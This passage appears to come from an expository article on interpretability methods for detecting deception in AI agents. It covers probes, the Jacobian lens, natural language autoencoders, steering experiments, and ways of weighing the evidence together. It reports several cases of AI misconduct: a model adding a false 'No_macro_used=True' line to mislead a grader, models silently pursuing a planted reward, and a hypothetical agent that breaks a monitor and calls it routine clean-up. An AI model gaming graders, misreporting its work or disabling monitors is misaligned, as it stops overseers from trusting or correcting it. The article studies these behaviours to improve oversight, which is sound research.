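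A probe adds little, though, if software can check the output for the hack. In one such experiment, described in the LessWrong post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the hacks that emerged in training were mostly lazy and obvious. The model almost never produced subtle hacks, so training could not reinforce them. A probe would be most useful for detecting subtle hacks, but this kind of training produces hardly any to test it on.

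Researchers can also look for structure in the network's activations without using a labelled collection. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, called features, so that it can approximate each activation by adding up just a few of them. The features have no labels at first, so a person or another model labels each one by looking at the texts where it is most active.

The label may be wrong in a way that this procedure can't detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that testers usually score a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. A label for something that merely accompanies the feature's real role can score well and then fail on different data. For example, *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features automatically labeled "deception" rarely fired while models were lying strategically.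 A feature may have received that label because it responds to text about deception, such as a crime novel, which may have little to do with what a network computes when it deceives somebody.

This is consistent with the EvilMath result. Panfilov and colleagues tested their direction against known lies and showed that it affected behaviour, whereas a label based on a few example texts hasn't been checked in either way.

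### The Jacobian lens

A probe detects only what a researcher has chosen in advance to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which does not require that choice. It takes an activation and returns a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

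To build it, they measure how small changes in the middle of the network affect the end. Let *h*_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and token position *t*, and *h*_final,t′ the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one, *t*′. The lens for layer ℓ is the average derivative of the second with respect to the first:

*J*_ℓ = E[ ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t ]

The average (E) covers all pairs of positions with *t*′ ≥ *t* in 1,000 prompts. Each entry of *J*_ℓ relates one number in layer ℓ to one number in the final layer. If raising the first by 0.01 raises the second by 0.03 in one context and by 0.01 in another, the derivatives are 3 and 1, which average to 2.

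To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J*_ℓ and then treat the result as if it came from the final layer:

lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and *W*_U is the unembedding, the table the model uses to turn its final activation into one score per vocabulary token. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

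A derivative from a single prompt mixes an activation's general effect on the model's output with its effect in that particular context. Averaging over prompts keeps the general effect. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count advanced, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or had classified suspicious search results as a prompt injection.

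For an investigator, this is close to a list of unspoken words, but the lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next word. The lens also approximates the rest of the network as a single linear step. And since *W*_U has one row per token, the lens can't show a concept that takes several tokens to write.

The last gap is serious for anyone looking for strategies, because a strategy like "switch off the monitor" spans several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but the Jacobian lens shows only "black". Adding the directions for the two words doesn't help, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same sum.

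Gurnee and colleagues' template lens avoids this problem by using a list of whole concepts. Researchers write the list in advance, build a representation of each concept, and compare the activation with each representation. The template lens can therefore find only concepts on the list, much as an investigator can choose only among the strategies they have written down.

Gong and colleagues tried to remove the need for a list. In their Concept Lens, a lens such as the Jacobian lens supplies possible first words, the model completes them into phrases, and a separate step scores each phrase against the activation. They tested it with five models on 2,400 sentences that hint at a concept without naming it. The right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of sentences when the first words came from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when they came from a related method, the R-lens. The figure for the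 template lens was 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, the top-ten rate was between 80.2% and 98.8%, so most misses happened because the system never generated the right phrase.

In one test, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. The model had apparently detected the contradiction but didn't mention it. An investigator deciding whether an agent was confused needs this kind of information, which the answers alone don't show.

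### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

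*L* = E[ ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² ]

where AR(*z*) is what the reconstructor produces. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. Others have since built their own NLAs, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports an FVE of 0.7 for a Qwen model after training on only 20,000 documents.

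The readable English comes from the preparation, in which both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The formula itself does not require it. Claude was prompted to describe what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about", and a penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the summaries introduce unknown biases. An NLA may therefore describe an activation in terms of thoughts and expectations partly because it learned to write that way.

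NLAs are most useful for suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA text mentioned Russian well before the reply. In one case, it did so before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

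In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like a deliberate lie about the tool's output. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method that traces the influence of features confirmed that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

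An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents' transcripts are often much longer, so the investigator has to choose which parts to cover.

### Swapping a planned rhyme

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation they have found by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts an example from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento", which suggests that the model used the Texas feature to produce its original answer.

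The Jacobian lens allows a similar swap. Every word has a direction in the activations, so researchers can measure how strongly an activation points along the directions for two words, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Gong and colleagues did the same kind of swap with concepts longer than a single word, and the models' answers shifted towards ones that fit the replacement concept.

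Identifying a plan requires a stricter test. The representation must be present before the action it concerns, and changing it must change what the model does leading up to that action. Rhyming couplets are convenient for this test because a poet who wants the second line to rhyme has to choose its ending before writing the words that lead up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

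They read the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They then edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, is a direction from "rabbit" to "mouse". They added it to the model's activation at the line break only:

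*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Something at the line break therefore affected a word several tokens later, which supports the claim that the model had planned the rhyme. But the method worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one, a more precise intervention, had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on the older Haiku 3.5 when the researchers read a different layer. The edit also contained the words "mouse" and "house", so it may have made those words more likely everywhere.

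A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the NLA text, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" there and steered the model with the difference at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" names a number, so this is better evidence that the model uses information about what will earn a reward.

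However, the behaviour is fragile. It changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker interpretation, in which the edit may act much like an extra sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The edit shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

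### NLA text is not testimony

An NLA produces fluent English about what a model is supposedly thinking, which makes its output easy to mistake for a confession. During training, the NLA on Claude Mythos Preview described the model as trying to mislead a grader. The task had forbidden macros, but the model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The macro and the false line are visible in the code, but the intention to mislead appears only in the NLA's description.

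Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made many false claims about the text the model had just read, and that more training didn't lower the rate. NLAs were right about general themes more often than about details. In one case, an NLA correctly identified a passage as being about Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers advise looking for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods. These checks all concern claims about the input, so they don't show how often an NLA is right about the model's reasons.

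Part of the problem is that the training objective may not penalize a false sentence if a true one is already enough to rebuild the activation. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In one control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general topic.

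Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial models, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, as if the verbaliser always wrote "red" to mean blue and the reconstructor learned to read "red" as blue. The reconstructor then recovers the right colour, but a human who reads the sentence gets it wrong. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the coded claims but still relied on the true ones.

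Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is evidence against codes that rely on exact wording. But a code in which "red" means blue could survive translation, because "rouge" could still be read as blue. An independent reconstructor is a better test for this kind of code.

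Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if an NLA made no factual errors. A description can identify a state well enough to pass the reconstruction test without explaining what the state does, which is what the investigator wants to know. They imagine an NLA that produces two claims about a state: it is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score might barely change.

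They also think that the advice to confirm NLA text by other methods fails where it matters most, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden aims. They are right that no such record exists, but somewhat too pessimistic about testing. An investigator can test a prediction based on the NLA's claim without knowing the aim in advance. If Mythos Preview added its false line for a grader, it should do so less often when steering weakens the representation of a grader, or when the prompt makes clear that nobody will grade the work. A passed test would support the claim about the grader, but it wouldn't settle whether "mislead" was the right word.

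Another proposed remedy is to change the NLA's reward. The LessWrong post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* claims that a different reward fixes most of the confabulation, but its full paper is still in preparation. An experiment by Dingeto gives some reason for caution. He rewarded a verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depends on, and the score rose because the verbaliser merged and rearranged its sentences. His independent check of individual claims found no improvement.

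His own solution, RECAP, changes the model being studied. Developers choose content they want to be able to read, and train small linear classifiers to predict it alongside the model's normal training. This makes the model more likely to keep that content in a readable form. In the artificial models, new NLAs then described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the NLA's claims about the chosen content were true less than half the time, but a separate probe could check them. It scored true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

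Dingeto also let an adversary rewrite the explanations to make them false while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probe still detected the false explanations with an AUC of 0.95, but without RECAP it did no better than chance (0.51). The result is promising for content that developers choose in advance, but they can't choose to track a hidden aim they haven't thought of. The model also had only 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

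### What "deceive" would have to mean

A tool can detect a direction in an agent's activations or the effect of changing it, but a statement in an incident report such as "the agent deceived the reviewer" is about beliefs and intentions. Even if the tool were perfect, someone would still have to specify which measurements would make that statement true.

In the simplest case, one part of the network corresponds to an intentional word such as "refuse". Some models have a single direction that reliably triggers refusals, so checking that direction is a reasonable way to tell whether the model is going to refuse. Deception could instead depend on several representations that are harmless individually, or the network could produce it in different ways in different situations, so that a probe trained on one kind of lie would miss another.

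The reason for an agent's behavior may also not be stored in any single place. A chess program, for example, can choose a move by searching through thousands of positions, without any one part of it recording why that move was better. If deception works like that, researchers could fail to find a deception feature even though the agent is deceiving people.

It is more practical to test the parts of strategic deception separately. Suppose the agent that broke the monitor tells a reviewer that it did a routine clean-up. For this to be strategic deception, the agent should represent that its edit broke the monitor and that the reviewer will believe otherwise after reading the message. Both representations should also affect what it writes. A model that writes "routine clean-up" after every task may be giving this reviewer false information, but it would have written the same sentence whatever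 the reviewer knew.

Each part can be tested. The probe for buggy code can test whether the agent registered the fault, and steering against the representation it detects can test whether the message depends on it. Experimenters can easily vary what the agent is told in the prompt about what the reviewer already knows. If the agent describes the edit as routine even to a reviewer who has just watched the monitor fail, it is probably not trying to manage what the reviewer believes. If it admits the fault to that reviewer but hides it from others, and steering against the representation of the fault also changes the message, then "deceived" is a fair description.

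## Comparing the three read-outs and weighing them together

Suppose an investigator has one result from each read-out for the agent that broke the monitor. The agent breaks it more often when the prompt suggests that nobody will review the change, the agent says it was tidying up, and the probe for faulty code fires. These results concern three different things (the agent's response to review, its stated purpose, and whether it registered a fault), and all of them could be true of an agent that tidies up carelessly when nobody checks, so counting them as two against one would be a mistake. Read-outs can only disagree if they measure the same variable at the same moment, on comparable scales and with a known margin of error.

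### The same variable

Games are useful here because the researchers know what the model has to infer. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), language models play a repeated game in which they and an opponent each choose A or B. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability *q*, which the model can estimate from past rounds. Researchers can use a probe to estimate *q* from the model's activations, and they can also ask the model for it.

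The model's action is informative about *q* only through the payoffs. In one of the study's sample prompts, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns it 4.2 or 4.4. B is better whatever the opponent does, so choosing it reveals nothing about *q*. Suppose instead that A earned 6 points against A and 2 against B, while B earned 3 and 5. A is then the better choice if

6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*)

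which simplifies to *q* > 0.5. Raising the last payoff from 5 to 9 moves the threshold to 0.7. A model that picks A in the first game and B in the second acts as if *q* were between 0.5 and 0.7, provided it is trying to score points and is competent at it.

For the broken monitor, a suitable variable would be whether the agent has registered that its new code stops the log. Researchers can test for this directly, both with a probe and by asking the agent. To test for it through behaviour, they could give the agent a later task that requires a working log and see whether it relies on this one.

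### The same moment

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured how far a question shifts the state it asks about. They trained probes for four states, such as being happy or interested, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, then recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. After every reply, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate its state from 0 to 9. They read the probe once over the reply and once at the start of the answer to the rating question.

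The ratings followed the later reading much more closely. Where the association was positive and significant, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in the ratings when read after the question, but 2.0% when read before it. The rating question moved the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score at the same position after an ordinary next message, and a question about the length of the reply moved it just as far. If a probe reading from the moment of the edit differs from an answer in a later interview, the interview may have caused the difference.

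The timing of readings also matters before the action. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses linear probes to detect a reasoning model's decision to use a tool before the decision appears in the text. If the model changes its decision while reasoning, a probe reading from the start of the reasoning and a sentence from the end could disagree and both be right. Investigators should record the token position of every reading, and the layer for every neural one.

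### A common scale

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a case in which a difference in measurement scale looks like hidden knowledge. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a probe, tested on types of argument it hadn't been trained on, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

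An AUC measures how well a score ranks the cases, but a yes-or-no answer also depends on the threshold. Villuri and colleagues therefore examined the margin, the model's output score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". The model answers "YES" whenever this margin is above zero. The margin ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, but its distribution lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the worst conclusions got a "YES". Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81%.

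Most of the apparent gap between the model's internal representation and its answer therefore came from a badly placed threshold. The remaining difference between probe and margin was 0.076 in this model and 0.008 in a model with 8 billion parameters. An investigator who can see the probabilities of the possible answers should compare the probe with them as well as with the word the model produced.

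The comparison can also show that there was nothing to find. When Villuri and colleagues asked a model where an ant would end up after a long series of moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to guessing. They would have called the result "concealment" if the probe had done well and the margin badly. By this they mean only that the information doesn't reach the answer, which can happen even if the model isn't trying to hide anything from the reader.

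### An error estimate for each read-out

A long transcript produces thousands of activations and many sentences, but they are not independent observations. If *n* observations come in groups of *m*, and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones when the aim is to estimate an average. Take 250 games of 30 rounds each, which makes 7,500 rounds, and suppose ρ is 0.5. They are worth about 484 independent rounds. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is then about 2.3 percentage points, not the 0.6 that 7,500 independent rounds would give. Villuri and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole argument types, since trials that share a type tend to go right or wrong together.

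### Agreement and difference

If the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske are right, agreement between comparable read-outs isn't enough to show that they are measuring what they should. Their 1959 paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treats every test score as a product of both the trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, researchers have to measure several traits by several methods and tabulate all the correlations.

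In their invented example, trait A measured by method 1 has these correlations with other scores:

| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trait A, measured by method 2 | 0.57 |
| Trait B, measured by method 2 | 0.22 |
| Trait B, measured by method 1 | 0.51 |

The 0.57 should be clearly above zero, which shows that different methods agree on one trait. It should also be higher than the 0.22, where the scores share neither trait nor method, and the 0.51, where they share only the method. A fourth criterion is that the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method is used. The two correlations between traits A and B, 0.51 and 0.22, differ by 0.29, which indicates how much a shared method can inflate a correlation.

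Many published tests failed these checks. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, as if the classmates had mostly been rating how good an impression each child made overall. Their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test.

The same can happen with an AI agent. A probe for "the code is faulty" and a probe for "nobody will review this" might both fire on long, difficult edits. Together they would seem to support a story of deliberate sabotage, although both readings come from the difficulty of the task. Also measuring something that should be unrelated, such as whether the user was polite, would help expose this.

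Martorell and Bianchi's ratings fail this kind of test. The rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. In one Llama model, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. Averaged over the models, happiness ratings did follow the happiness probe (0.33), so a study of happiness alone would have found agreement.

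Researchers now apply these criteria to language models. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) ran 360 tests on measurements of simulated users' personalities. Different methods agreed significantly in 99% of the tests, but only 68% also met both requirements for telling the traits apart. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted the approach to 56 benchmarks, testing whether benchmarks said to measure the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks said to measure different concepts.

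Campbell and Fiske describe the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Agreement shows reliability when the two methods are very similar and validity when they are very different. Comparing two probes on neighbouring layers therefore checks reliability, while comparing a probe with an experiment on the agent's actions comes much closer to testing validity.

### What a model infers and what it says

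Sobotka and colleagues compared probes with statements in three kinds of games, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played the repeated A-or-B games, a simplified poker with three players and 20 cards, and a party game called The Chameleon. In The Chameleon, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

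The researchers trained linear probes on the activations from just before the model acted, and separately asked the model the same question in words. There were five hidden variables:

- the opponent's probability of playing A
- the Nash equilibrium of a game, meaning the pair of mixed strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone
- an opponent's poker card
- the chameleon's identity
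- the secret word

They scored the first two by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time and the model's estimate is 50%, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2.

The probes were more accurate than the model's statements for every variable except the secret word, probably because the researchers built that probe differently. They trained the other four on games with known answers. They judged that predicting the secret word directly would need a much more complex probe, so they measured how closely the activation lined up with the model's own embedding of each candidate word, which is the list of numbers that represents the word as input. Because they didn't train this probe to be accurate, its low score doesn't show that the model's statements contained information missing from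 its internal representations.

The other four comparisons have the opposite bias, because they set a trained instrument against the answers of a model that was not trained for the task. In the A-or-B games, for example, the probes learned from 2,600 labelled games, while the model only answered a question. Some of the probes' advantage could come from learning to correct the model's estimates, much as moving a threshold corrected the answers of Villuri and colleagues' model.

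As a control, Sobotka and colleagues trained a predictor as simple as the probe on the raw facts in the prompt. It was almost as accurate as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves. But it predicted the Nash equilibrium no better than chance, while the probe was well above chance. The model had therefore done some of the computation needed to find the equilibrium.

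### From observation to belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues distinguish two ways play can go wrong. The observation-belief gap is the difference between the hidden fact and the best estimate a probe can recover. The belief-action gap is the failure to turn that estimate into a good move. They use "internal belief" loosely, for anything a linear probe can recover, whether or not the model's actions depend on it.

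The observation-belief gap grew when the model had to combine several steps. When the two possible types of opponent differed only in how often they played A, probes on the larger models identified the type with over 75% accuracy. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different habits in red and blue rounds.

The gap also grew over time. By Bayes' rule, a new observation should change the log odds between types 1 and 2 by

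log(π₁(*a*) / π₂(*a*))

where π₁(*a*) and π₂(*a*) are the probabilities that each type takes the observed action *a*. In one prompt, type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 does so 63% of the time. Seeing one A should multiply the odds of type 2 by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, which takes a 50% belief to 69%. The beliefs recovered from Llama changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later on. The correlation between the actual and the correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10.

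To measure the belief-action gap, the researchers calculated what the model would have earned by always choosing the best response to its decoded belief about the opponent. This would have raised its expected payoff in about 95% of the games. That figure counts any improvement, however small. The main comparison is with the model's full mix of actions, so a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still be counted. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance from the payoff of random choice to the best possible payoff, and acting on the decoded belief would have recovered 96.2% of the rest.

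This result shows that the model had enough information to play better, but not that it "knew" the right move and ignored it. The calculation uses a belief about the opponent's strategy, which simple counting predicts nearly as well as the probe does. The shortfall also appeared when the researchers used the model's stated beliefs, so it doesn't depend on trusting the probe.

Steering suggests that the models make some use of the decoded information. In about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%, pushing the activations towards a different opponent strategy moved the model's choice of action closer to what it would be against such an opponent. In poker, gpt-oss stayed near chance. Part of the problem was that Llama had an irrelevant preference for the action labelled "A", even when the researchers listed B first.

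A model can also play well when probes do poorly. In the hardest version of the task, where the types differed only in their payoffs, probes were worst at identifying the type, yet Llama chose the best response 94% of the time. Its actions may have depended directly on the history and the payoffs, without an intermediate estimate of the type. An investigator therefore can't assume that a model has a wrong belief because it moved badly, or that a probe could decode its belief because it moved well.

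The gap between stated beliefs and actions is smaller in some newer models. In games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini could have gained by acting on its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of trials, though this rose to 28.1% with three actions. Its activations aren't public, so this comparison covers only its stated beliefs and actions.

### Following belief and action through one trace

Sobotka and colleagues took one reading before each action. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) took one after every sentence of the model's reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each, 50 against each of five opponents: always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a random player. The model saw the payoffs and the last ten rounds but wasn't told which type of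 opponent it faced.

The researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence and forced the model to answer one of two multiple-choice questions, about who the opponent was or what it would play. They recorded each answer's probability at the network's final layer. Although these numbers come from inside the network, they are a graded self-report, because they show what the model would say if someone interrupted it. The method does align the two readings in time and express both as probabilities.

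The answer about the opponent usually settled before the answer about the move. It reached its final value at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning against always-defect and 88% against tit-for-tat, while the chosen action settled at 98%. For every opponent, changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse.

We would expect this order if the belief guides the action, but it doesn't prove that it does. The prompt told the model to announce its move at the end, and rereading the history could affect the belief first and the action later without one causing the other. Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't alter the belief to see whether the action changed too, but they suggest doing so in future work.

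Reasoning raised correct identifications of always-cooperate from 1.7% to 87.8%. Against tit-for-tat, correct identifications barely changed (49.3% to 51.4%), and the probability of the best move fell from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had identified the opponent correctly at some earlier point. In one such round, it identified the opponent as tit-for-tat with near certainty for 17 sentences, then reread an old defection and switched to a wrong answer.

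The researchers checked after every sentence, there were only five options, and the probabilities often swung wildly, so many traces would have passed through the right answer at least briefly. This makes the 94.6% less striking. It would help to know how many of the rounds that ended correctly had passed through a wrong answer. Some of the wrong final answers were also reasonable, since tit-for-tat and always-defect have identical records after ten rounds of mutual defection. Still, an investigator who saw only the last answer would conclude that the model never recognised the opponent, when in many cases it had done so and then switched to a wrong answer.

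### Concepts that never reach the text

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also read the activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes more likely. In one tit-for-tat game, "exploit" appeared in the lens 605 tokens before the model wrote it. They then looked for seven families of words across all the games. The table gives the share of rounds in which a family appeared among the lens's top 20 words but never in the written reasoning.

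| Word family (examples) | In the lens but not the text |
|---|---|
| Self as victim ("sucker", "naive") | 96.9% |
| Exploitation ("exploit", "exploited") | 73.9% |
| Punishment ("punish", "retaliate") | 70.6% |
| Giving up ("forever", "permanent") | 68.3% |
| Hedging ("unlikely", "confused") | 47.4% |
| Risk ("betray", "gamble") | 46.8% |
| Reciprocity ("mirror", "tit", "forgive") | 2.4% |

Three families fall between 68% and 74%, but the full range is too wide for a single figure to describe how much the model leaves unwritten. The rates depend heavily on which words the researchers looked for. The model often discusses the strategy tit-for-tat, whose name includes the search word "tit", so reciprocity almost always appears in its text. It has little reason to write "sucker" and can make the same point by noting that it would get zero points.

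The lens also has many chances to produce a match. If a family appeared in the top 20 by accident at only one token in 1,000, the probability of at least one accidental match in a 2,000-token trace would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. There is some evidence that the matches aren't all accidents. Exploitation words appeared in 13.9% of the segments of a trace against always-defect, which can't be exploited, and in 22.7% against always-cooperate. But five of the seven families followed much the same course against every opponent, so they may reflect the general topic of the game more than the model's view of its opponent.

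A network computes far more than it can write down, and most of what it leaves out is unnecessary for the text. The researchers' term for these figures, "suppression rates", suggests that something held the words back. Concealment requires that the model could have reported the concept but left it out because of how a reader would respond, and nothing in these games gave it a reason to mislead a reader.

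### Multiplying the evidence

An investigator with comparable readings still has to decide how much each should count. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the agent is concealing something, divided by its probability if it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds of concealment are 1 to 9, or 10%. A behavioural experiment has a likelihood ratio of 3, a probe 2, and the text of an NLA (a natural language autoencoder) 4. If their errors are independent, the odds become

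(1 / 9) × 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 / 9

which is a probability of about 73%.

However, the probe and the NLA read the same activations. The investigator could check how much they overlap by applying both to 400 cases of known concealment and 400 innocent ones:

| Result | Concealment (400 cases) | Innocent (400 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The probe raises an alarm | 200 | 100 |
| The NLA raises an alarm | 320 | 80 |
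| Both raise an alarm | 180 | 75 |

The ratios of 2 and 4 come from the first two rows. If the errors were independent, we would expect both alarms in about 400 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 20 innocent cases, but there are 75. Once the probe has fired, the NLA raises an alarm in 90% of the concealment cases and 75% of the innocent ones, so its alarm adds a factor of only 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. If the behavioural experiment is independent of both, the odds are now

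(1 / 9) × 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 7.2 / 9

or about 44%. Treating the two instruments as independent would have turned a case that is slightly more likely to be innocent into a probable concealment.

The two alarms together give 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, which is less than the 4 from the NLA alone, because in the table the NLA's false alarms occur almost entirely where the probe also misfires. A joint alarm may therefore mean that the case is one that triggers false alarms in both. Using only the NLA's 4 would give a probability of 57%, but it would ignore the probe's result, which is relevant.

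The absence of an alarm is also evidence. The probe raises no alarm in half of the concealment cases and three quarters of the innocent ones, so this result multiplies the odds of concealment by 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. An investigator who includes every alarm but leaves out the instruments that raised none will overestimate the probability of concealment.

The ratios are uncertain. If the ratio of 4 came from only 20 cases of each kind, with 16 alarms in one kind and 4 in the other, its 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 9.9. Even if the instruments were fully independent and the other numbers were exact, the final probability could range from 52% to 87%.

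### Where shared errors come from

Researchers often use one language model to grade several read-outs. It may judge whether the action was harmful, whether the reasoning was deceptive and whether the NLA text mentions deception. Campbell and Fiske cite early work on the halo effect in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voices correlated at 0.63. A grader that has just seen an agent break a monitor could similarly find deceit in an ambiguous sentence. Separate graders are safer, provided none of them sees the other results. Contreras also stopped language-model judges from rating models made by their own provider.

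A probe trained on a grader's labels can reproduce the grader's mistakes. Villuri and colleagues found that rough automatic labels of answer correctness could create an apparent signal in a probe, and that the signal survived tests on new material. In ordinary text generation, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or outperformed the probes. If researchers also use the same rough labels to score the model's statements, the probe and the statements can agree because of an error in the labels.

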